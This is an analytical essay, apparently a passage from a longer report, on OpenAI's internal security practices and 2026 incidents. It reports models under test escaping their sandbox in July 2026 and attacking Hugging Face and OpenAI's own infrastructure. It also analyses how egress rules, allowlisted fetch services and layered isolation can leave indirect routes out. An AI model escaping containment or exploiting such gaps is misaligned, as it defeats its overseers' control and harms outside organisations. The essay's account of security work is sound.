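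Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the newspaper that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". He also addressed the risk of infiltration. Federal and California law bars OpenAI from turning people away because of their nationality, and Knight did not want to lose foreign talent anyway. "It comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out," he said.

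By July 2025 OpenAI was reportedly screening individuals more carefully and limiting how much each of them could see. Knight's interview appeared in the summer of 2024, when McKay says the tightening began.

### Calvin French-Owen's year at OpenAI

The most useful account from mid-2025 is a blog post by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, which covers most of the reported tightening. He published it on 15 July 2025, eight days after the Financial Times article, and described his time at the company. According to Shibu (2025), in *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, he wrote that there was no "personal drama" behind his departure. He therefore had less reason than a dismissed employee to make the company look bad.

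French-Owen called OpenAI "a very secretive place" and said he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* takes "anyone" to mean people outside the company, which would make this ordinary business confidentiality. If he also meant his colleagues, he was describing tenting first-hand.

French-Owen's remarks about Slack, the workplace messaging service, are clearer evidence of limits on what employees could read. OpenAI used Slack for nearly everything, and he estimated that he received about ten emails while there. The company had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, so employees could not all read the same discussions. He also regularly saw press stories about things OpenAI had not yet announced internally. Evidently the company was keeping some information from most of its staff, and people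 with access were passing it to reporters.

*Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) quotes French-Owen's description of OpenAI's code as "a giant monorepo", mostly written in Python. A monorepo is a single store that holds most of a company's code. The passage describes how inconsistent the code looked, but not who could read which parts.

A monorepo suits a company that wants to move fast because engineers can reuse or fix a colleague's code without finding out who owns it and asking for access. French-Owen described small groups starting projects without permission, with others joining once the work looked promising. His own team of 17 people built Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, in seven weeks. The work might have taken much longer if each of them had needed separate approval for every piece of code they touched.

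French-Owen's account also suggests that growth was a motive for the tightening, apart from concerns about DeepSeek or spies. OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees when he arrived and over 3,000 a year later. If everyone at the company could read a certain secret, and each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the formula used earlier for tents would put the chance of at least one leak at about 63% with 1,000 people and about 95% with 3,000. The real figures would be lower, because many employees never had access to technical work. But the same access rules that were tolerable for a small laboratory become riskier with every new hire.

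### The Reuters investigation of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Reuters published the most detailed staff criticism of OpenAI's security so far, based on accounts from five people familiar with the matter (carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Some former employees told Reuters that the discovery of the device had not surprised them.

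The five people said staff had raised concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and board, in some cases before ChatGPT existed. The staff argued that the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

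The most specific complaint was that anyone at OpenAI with access to the monorepo could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their jobs. For example, an engineer who maintained a payment page might have been able to read code from a research project.

The monorepo's size used to offer some protection, since a thief had to find the valuable parts among dense, complicated code. AI agents have weakened that protection because they can search the code quickly.

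An old permission to read code can become more dangerous when search improves, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose 50 people work on a secret project, another 950 can read its code, and each of the 50 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the secret. If the code is so hard to search that each of the other 950 is only a tenth as likely to leak it, the chance of at least one leak is about 13.5%. If an AI agent makes the secret as easy for them to find as it is for the project's members, the chance rises to about 63%. If the 950 couldn't read the code, it would be about 5%.

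Reuters also reported that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Such notes may be more useful to an intruder than code, because they explain in plain language what the researchers tried and whether it worked. The 2023 hacker had taken the same kind of material from the forum.

A third weakness concerned OpenAI's internal tools for testing its models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that three of the sources said researchers' changes to these tools had not always gone through regular security reviews.

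OpenAI answered each of the three points, and for none of them is it clear exactly when the weakness existed.

| Reported weakness | What is known about its date | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to the code could read about unrelated sensitive projects | The monorepo existed in French-Owen's time and was still in use in September 2026, but it is unclear when sensitive projects were in it | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. The monorepo holds neither all of the code nor any model weights |
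| Much research documentation was on GitHub and Slack | "In the past", according to Reuters | The company has restricted access to sensitive work, which one of the five people confirmed |
| Test tools did not get regular security reviews | Before November 2026 | The reviews are now regular |

OpenAI's answers are largely compatible with the complaints. The company did not deny having a monorepo, and its statements about documents and reviews describe the present, while the five people mostly described the past. Because OpenAI referred only to "much of" its most sensitive work, some of that work may have stayed in the shared store.

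The answer about weights is credible because it is consistent with the separate storage and multi-party approval that OpenAI described in June 2024. The complaint about the monorepo is therefore about algorithmic secrets.

Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. "The actions we've taken recently show that programme doing its job," she told Reuters. Her statement fairly describes the discovery of a hidden recorder, but it does not address the complaint that management had heard about weaknesses for years and done too little.

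Two of the people said that OpenAI had begun to change course. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, had taken over an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. One of the two said he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

OpenAI has partly confirmed this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI said 25% of its "product engineers" had taken part in a security sprint, a short, concentrated effort to find and fix weaknesses. The two figures probably refer to the same event. But a sprint may take an engineer a few weeks, and reassignment sounds longer, so it is unclear how much lasting effort OpenAI added. Neither account gives the number of engineers.

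OpenAI was preparing a second sprint but did not give a start date. On 2 November 2026, the day before the Reuters story, it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to challenge OpenAI's defences. OpenAI also planned to more than quadruple its rewards to outsiders who find critical flaws.

These efforts could be read as an admission that the 2025 tightening had not been enough. The threat had also changed by then, because AI agents had become much better at searching code and breaking into systems. OpenAI's own test models attacked outside servers a month before the August reassignment, and this is a more likely trigger for it than anything DeepSeek did in early 2025.

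Reuters's sources said that extra security controls take up engineers' time and slow the work. The controls could also complicate plans by OpenAI and Anthropic to go public. According to EconoTimes, Reuters added that relatively open research helps both companies recruit people and encourages creative work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X about the leaders of AI companies, "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure."

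### Can the monorepo and the tents both be real?

The Reuters investigation and the Financial Times report seem to contradict each other. One says staff had to check whether a colleague was in the right tent before discussing a project, while the other says anyone with access to the code could read about projects unrelated to their work. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) had described the July 2025 measures as "a sweeping shift in OpenAI's internal controls". If the shift had been that sweeping, it should have ended such broad access to the code.

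The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI put only selected projects in tents. On GitHub, permission to read code generally applies to a whole repository, and Plumb (2026) points out in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that monorepos do not isolate projects the way separate repositories do. The simplest way to restrict access to one project's code is therefore to move it out of the monorepo, which OpenAI says it has done with much of its most sensitive work. A few projects would then have their own repositories and access lists, while the rest stayed in the monorepo.

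They are also compatible if the tents restricted conversation more than access to code. The best-known example, the rule about Strawberry, limited what staff could say in open office space. A manager worried about press leaks might restrict meetings and Slack channels without thinking about the repository, because few people outside a project would search its code to find out what it was for. This would keep the secret fairly safe from gossip, but a spy could still get it easily.

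Timing could also explain the difference. Some of the warnings predate ChatGPT and therefore every reported tent. If the complaint about the monorepo comes mainly from those years, OpenAI may have fixed the worst of the problem before the Financial Times article. French-Owen's account does not rule this out, since a company can keep using a monorepo after moving the most sensitive code out of it.

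The accounts would contradict each other if, in mid-2025, the training code for a tented project was in the monorepo and open to every engineer. The tent would then have done little to stop anyone who deliberately looked for the code. An intruder could have reached it through any engineer's account, even if that engineer had never heard of the project.

To tell whether the o1 tent limited access to code, we would need to know where the training code was in the summer of 2024, when staff were supposedly checking who was in the tent, and how many people could open it compared with how many were on the tent's list. If 60 people were in the tent, it was a real limit if 65 could read the code, but covered little more than talk if 1,000 could. The dates on which OpenAI moved sensitive projects into separate repositories would show whether the 2025 tightening reached the code at all. GitHub keeps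 records of permissions and of when a repository was created, so OpenAI could probably answer these questions in an afternoon.

For now, it seems most likely that OpenAI used tents only for selected projects. The Financial Times wrote about sensitive projects, not all of the company's work, OpenAI mentioned separate repositories in its reply to Reuters, and one of Reuters's sources confirmed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. But Reuters's five sources said that some sensitive projects were visible in the monorepo, so OpenAI probably left out some projects that should have been in a tent.

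### The search for leakers

In February 2026 Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff were using a custom version of ChatGPT to find employees who leaked to the press. Her source was one person familiar with the matter.

According to The Decoder, when a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can access internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It looks for files and channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

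The method works much better in a company with tents, which limit who can see what. Suppose a story contains a detail from each of three documents. If 60 people could open each document but only five could open all three, the investigators have five suspects. If the whole company could open all three, they have thousands. The tool would be of little use unless access differed between documents, so Palazzolo's report is weak additional evidence that OpenAI had such limits by early 2026.

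Being on all three lists doesn't prove guilt. If two people each leaked part of the story, or someone repeated what she heard at lunch, the tool would point to an innocent colleague who had read everything. The tool is also a security risk, since an intruder who took it over could search every tent at once.

The same search could identify an employee who told a reporter about real misconduct. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. The three dispute the company's account, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whoever is right, other employees could reasonably conclude that staying anonymous is safer.

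Several newspapers have reported that OpenAI put speed before security, but nearly all their sources are anonymous, which makes the staff accounts harder to weigh. Outsiders cannot tell how many separate people are behind the reports. Some of the five people who spoke to Reuters may also have spoken to The New York Times.

### Warnings about the testing of new models

New York Times reporters saw emails in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman wrote the newspaper's report, dated 29 September 2026. Business Standard published a shortened version, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

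The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, in July 2026, models under test broke out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

The executives answered the warning but chose to keep to the schedule, so the headline's "ignored" is not quite accurate, though what they did is arguably worse. The emails are stronger evidence than a former employee's memory of a conversation because the senders wrote them before anyone knew what would happen. They do not show that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have stopped the attack.

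The two employees were worried about what OpenAI's technology itself might do, whereas the tents and fingerprint readers in the July 2025 article are meant to keep people away from it. Of the controls reported in 2025, only the offline systems and the egress rule could do much to keep a model from leaving its test environment.

Independent security researchers also told the newspaper that they had recently found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. Other flaws would have let them see the company's code and users' ChatGPT conversations. This was three years after the hacker got into the staff forum, and at least a year after OpenAI reportedly tightened its internal security. Tenting can limit the damage from such a bug, but it helps much less if most of the code is in one place.

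The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their findings. According to the summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the company said it was committed to safety and had acted promptly on reported issues. Both statements could be true if OpenAI was slow to take the reports seriously but fixed the flaws quickly once it did. The dates when the researchers wrote to OpenAI and when it fixed each flaw would show how long its systems stayed exposed.

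## Court records and incidents of 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment. In September, staff found a recording device in an executive conference room. The models' escape partly tests the egress rule, and the recording device partly tests the fingerprint checks and the tents. Both incidents happened a year or more after the Financial Times reported the tightening, so the 2025 controls should have been in place.

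### The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October 2026, and OpenAI has fired him. He faces a federal charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, but has not been convicted. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), he did not enter a plea at his first court appearance on 13 October.

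Prosecutors have charged the defendant with recording, not with stealing trade secrets, and they can prove the charge without showing that he captured anything valuable. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, went further in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), linking the arrest to his office's pursuit of people "who seek to steal our technology".

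The same announcement summarises the criminal complaint. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or join meetings there.

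According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), Alfozan allegedly entered the room on 5 October and seemed to look behind the television. He also allegedly left a bag unattended in a different room that day. OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder similar to the first.

Some later coverage confuses these dates. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* and the text of Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) both give 5 October as the date he planted the device. He cannot have planted the first recorder then, because OpenAI had found it five days earlier. ABC News, citing an FBI affidavit, reports that a hidden camera caught him checking the device, which fits the Justice Department's dates better.

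Prosecutors also allege that before 28 September he used a "productivity tool" to ask about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. The FBI says he used his wife's AI chatbot to work out how to plant a recorder (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). A public chatbot could have explained how to hide a recorder in any office, but he would have needed a source inside OpenAI to learn which room to choose and when people would be in it.

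OpenAI said it used its AI models to find out what the device was and where it came from, and that this led it to a specific employee. It then went to the FBI. It is hard to judge how much the models contributed. They may have saved investigators many hours of searching, but a jury can assess the camera footage and the bag containing his ID without trusting a model.

### The recordings and the dispute over bail

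Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the files include dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026". Many allegedly include discussions of "what may be trade secrets". Focal News, citing court records, reports that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government, and that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content.

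If the filings are accurate, the recorder behind the television was in place for only about two days, so it cannot have made the recordings from early September. Those must have come from another device, such as the second recorder or a phone. OpenAI found the one behind the television quickly, but the recording may have gone on for most of a month before that.

Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

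His lawyer, David Rizk, is contesting the case. Rizk's motion for release said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that his client was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete. The two sides contradict each other less than it seems, because a recording can contain a trade secret even if nobody has shown that the person who made it meant to steal one, and prosecutors wrote only that the discussions "may be" trade secrets.

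Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held in custody, but on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke the release, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. They consider him likely to flee, alleging, for instance, that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which his wife and infant son left the country in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

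A bail ruling is weak evidence about guilt, because it mainly concerns whether the defendant will come back to court. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

### What a door check can do about a colleague

Because Alfozan worked in the building, the checks at its entrance could not have stopped him, and only a check at the conference room could have kept him out.

Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to be in the room, so the fingerprint reader on its door should have kept him out. Somebody nevertheless got in on about 28 September and was alone long enough to reach behind a television.

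The most likely explanation is that the room had no fingerprint reader. According to the most credible version of the July 2025 report, only "certain rooms" had fingerprint checks, and OpenAI may have chosen laboratories over meeting rooms. The FBI affidavit says executives also used this room to brief government officials and business partners. A company can't easily ask every visitor to enrol a fingerprint, and staff who repeatedly have to let guests in may start leaving the door open.

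It is also possible that the room had a reader but it didn't keep the wrong person out. Someone can walk in behind a colleague, or enter while cleaners have the door open. The access list could also have included people without authority to use the room, for example if OpenAI had once given everyone on the floor access and never revoked it. The reader would then have worked correctly and still admitted the wrong person.

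If the room had no reader, OpenAI's checks did not cover a room where people discussed its most sensitive plans, and the case is not evidence of how well the readers work. If it had one, the control failed against someone it was meant to stop.

His alleged entry on 5 October is poor evidence either way. OpenAI had known about the recorder for five days, and a hidden camera was running, so its security staff may have left the room accessible, hoping that whoever planted the recorder would return.

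### Tents, recorders and the network

The recorder also exposes a weakness in tenting. The rule about checking who is in the tent works only for people the speakers can see. When everyone in a closed room is in the tent, they can talk freely, and a hidden recorder picks up everything they say.

An executive meeting room is an especially bad place for this to happen. In the earlier example of a project split into five parts, 200 people each knew one part and only ten leaders knew all five. Recruiting one of the 200 would give a spy a fifth of the project, whereas a recorder in the room where the leaders meet could capture all of it. Dividing a project more finely makes the few places where the parts come together more valuable to a spy, so OpenAI would have to protect those places better than the rest.

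The egress rule could not have helped with the recorder, because someone who collects it and carries it home sends nothing through the company's gateway. Speech recorded at 64 kilobits per second takes up about 29 megabytes an hour, so two eight-hour working days would produce about 460 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory chip the size of a fingernail.

The alleged Dropbox uploads could be a better test of the rule. If Alfozan sent the files from a company laptop in the office, either the egress rule did not cover laptops or someone had approved Dropbox as a destination. The first is more likely, since the rule OpenAI described in 2024 applied to its research environment, and he worked on the product team. If he uploaded them from his own computer at home, the rule could not have blocked them. It is unclear which machine he allegedly used or what the files were.

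He allegedly asked the productivity tool about things most companies let all their staff look up, so limiting the tool to information he could already access, as the RAND team advises, would have made little difference. OpenAI could hide executives' rooms and calendars from ordinary employees, but that would make meetings harder to arrange. The searches left a record, which prosecutors are now using.

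OpenAI's staff found the recorder, rather than any of the controls reported in 2025. The newspaper's list did not include searching rooms for hidden devices. A company that searches a room once a week would find a device after three and a half days on average, if the search always works and the device is equally likely to arrive on any day. OpenAI took about two days. Staff may have found the recorder in a routine search or because somebody happened to look behind the television, which would be much less reassuring.

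### Vetting and an employee hired in July 2025

Alfozan joined OpenAI in the same month that the Financial Times reported the company had tightened its vetting, so he may have passed the new checks. It is unclear what they involved for a product engineer.

Even a thorough check at hiring would have missed part of what prosecutors now cite. Focal News reports that he used WhatsApp to discuss AI initiatives in Saudi Arabia with a member of the royal family, and was also in touch with representatives of a Saudi ministry. The only exchange with a reported date took place in May 2026, ten months after he joined OpenAI. The company would have had to keep investigating its employees' private lives after hiring them to detect such contacts. Most of the contacts it found would be innocent, since an engineer may well advise people in his home country about his field.

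CNBC described him as a venture partner at a Saudi venture capital firm, according to Bot Mutiny's November article. A firm can ask all its staff, whatever their nationality, to declare such outside business roles. It is unclear when he took on the role or whether OpenAI knew about it.

The senators who wrote to OpenAI in April 2026 had asked how many Chinese nationals it employed. If the allegations are true, the Alfozan case supports the view that insiders are a real threat, but it is a poor argument for screening by nationality, because Alfozan would not have been in the senators' count.

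### The network rules before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally reached the public internet despite the company's outbound controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the network rules that had applied to training and testing jobs. Each job ran in its own container, an isolated environment with basic tools such as a command line. OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately, and the settings could differ between datasets or jobs. It intended some jobs to run without internet access or tools, while others needed limited browsing or had to install software.

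OpenAI tried to meet those needs without connecting the containers directly to outside sites. Containers installed software from copies the company kept on its own network. Some could also read web pages through a cache, a service that fetched pages for them, under centrally enforced controls.

OpenAI wrote that these arrangements balanced security and usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time, and that the restrictiveness of the rules "varied by workload". Some variation is reasonable, since a model learning to answer questions from current web pages needs to read some, while one taking a mathematics test does not. But an intruder can look for the loosest rule. If 95 jobs out of 100 can reach nothing outside and five can browse, the security of the whole environment may depend on those five and on how well OpenAI separates them from the rest.

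### The measures OpenAI has announced since

OpenAI says it is "narrowing or removing" outbound access across its research clusters. The table compares its account of the new rules with the two earlier ones.

| Period | Outbound traffic | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Blocked unless OpenAI had approved the destination | Allowed if other protections made up for them |
| Before July 2026 | Varied by job, from no internet access to limited browsing or software installation | Part of each job's settings |
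| Announced after July 2026 | Limited to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, with no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk jobs | High-risk jobs may use a cached web service where a specific workflow needs it. Other research jobs may use it case by case, including to fetch live pages |

Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce the limits, and OpenAI has added controls meant to stop a job from changing its own network boundary. High-risk code must also run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the physical one. Such code has two layers of network isolation, one at the virtual machine and one at the wider cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the internal services that these jobs can still reach.

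The value of a second layer depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an intruder can use. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both layers have one is only 0.25%. If half of the flaws in the first layer also affect the second, perhaps because both use the same software, the chance is at least 2.5%, ten times as high. OpenAI calls the layers independent, but finding out how independent they are would take a detailed inspection.

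OpenAI lists all of this under "Changes made", although much of the work it describes was still in progress. It writes that high-risk jobs "are prohibited" from getting internet access, which sounds like a rule already in force. Outbound access in general "is being restricted", so OpenAI apparently had not finished that part when it published the report.

### Was the 2024 statement wrong?

In June 2024, OpenAI said, without qualification, that it blocked outgoing traffic by default. That statement is hard to reconcile with an environment where the rules varied by job and some jobs could browse the web.

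The statement may have been wrong, or may have stopped being true by 2026. OpenAI now presents a limit to approved destinations as a change, but there would have been little to change if a strict limit had always been in place. However, a company can only narrow access it already controls in some way, so the wording also fits an existing list that had grown too long.

The 2024 statement may instead have been about other machines, but this explanation is not very convincing. OpenAI made the statement in a post about the supercomputers on which it trains its models, and it could have run the containers under separate rules. However, OpenAI describes the container service as part of its research environment and used it for training as well as tests. A reader of the 2024 post would have assumed that the rule covered the service.

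Approved exceptions best explain the difference. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it allowed exceptions, and it now says that the jobs involved in the July incident had no direct internet access, so the default seems to have applied to them. But a rule about direct connections can be much weaker than it sounds. If the only entry on a job's allowlist is an internal service that fetches web pages, the job can read millions of pages while complying with a deny-by-default rule.

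The 2024 statement was probably accurate about direct connections but unreliable about what a job could reach indirectly. OpenAI's new rule for high-risk jobs covers both direct and indirect access, so it is stricter than the old one, although "deny by default" describes both rules.

This also makes it harder to interpret the Financial Times's 2025 report of offline systems. An engineer might call a container offline because it has no direct internet access, even though it could share internal services with machines that are online. If the newspaper's sources meant containers like these, the systems were less isolated than most readers would have assumed.

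### Controls designed for thieves

OpenAI had presented its controls mainly as protection against people who wanted to steal its weights or methods. The container rules were also partly meant to let it see what a model was doing on the network. But the reported tightening focused on rivals, spies and employees, not on models under test, which start inside the protected environment as insiders do.

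Egress rules apply to a model as well as to a thief, but defences that rely on the size of the weights only work against copying them. OpenAI's new measures include monitoring approved connections for unusual volumes of data. This could catch someone copying weights, but a model that only looked something up would send too little data to stand out.

There is no sign that anyone took weights in the recording case. OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" of Alfozan improperly accessing or removing model weights, source code or customer data. It said this before the November coverage of the alleged Dropbox uploads and photographs, so its position on source code could have changed since. The statement about weights is more likely to still be accurate, because several terabytes of data are too much to photograph.

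It is less clear whether weights were stolen in the July incident. OpenAI said that the models' activity did not affect its customer data or the functioning and availability of its products, but it did not mention weights in that assurance. OpenAI's summary of the incident does not report that any were stolen, but it does say that the models attacked the company's internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty with an explicit statement about weights, like the one it made about Alfozan.
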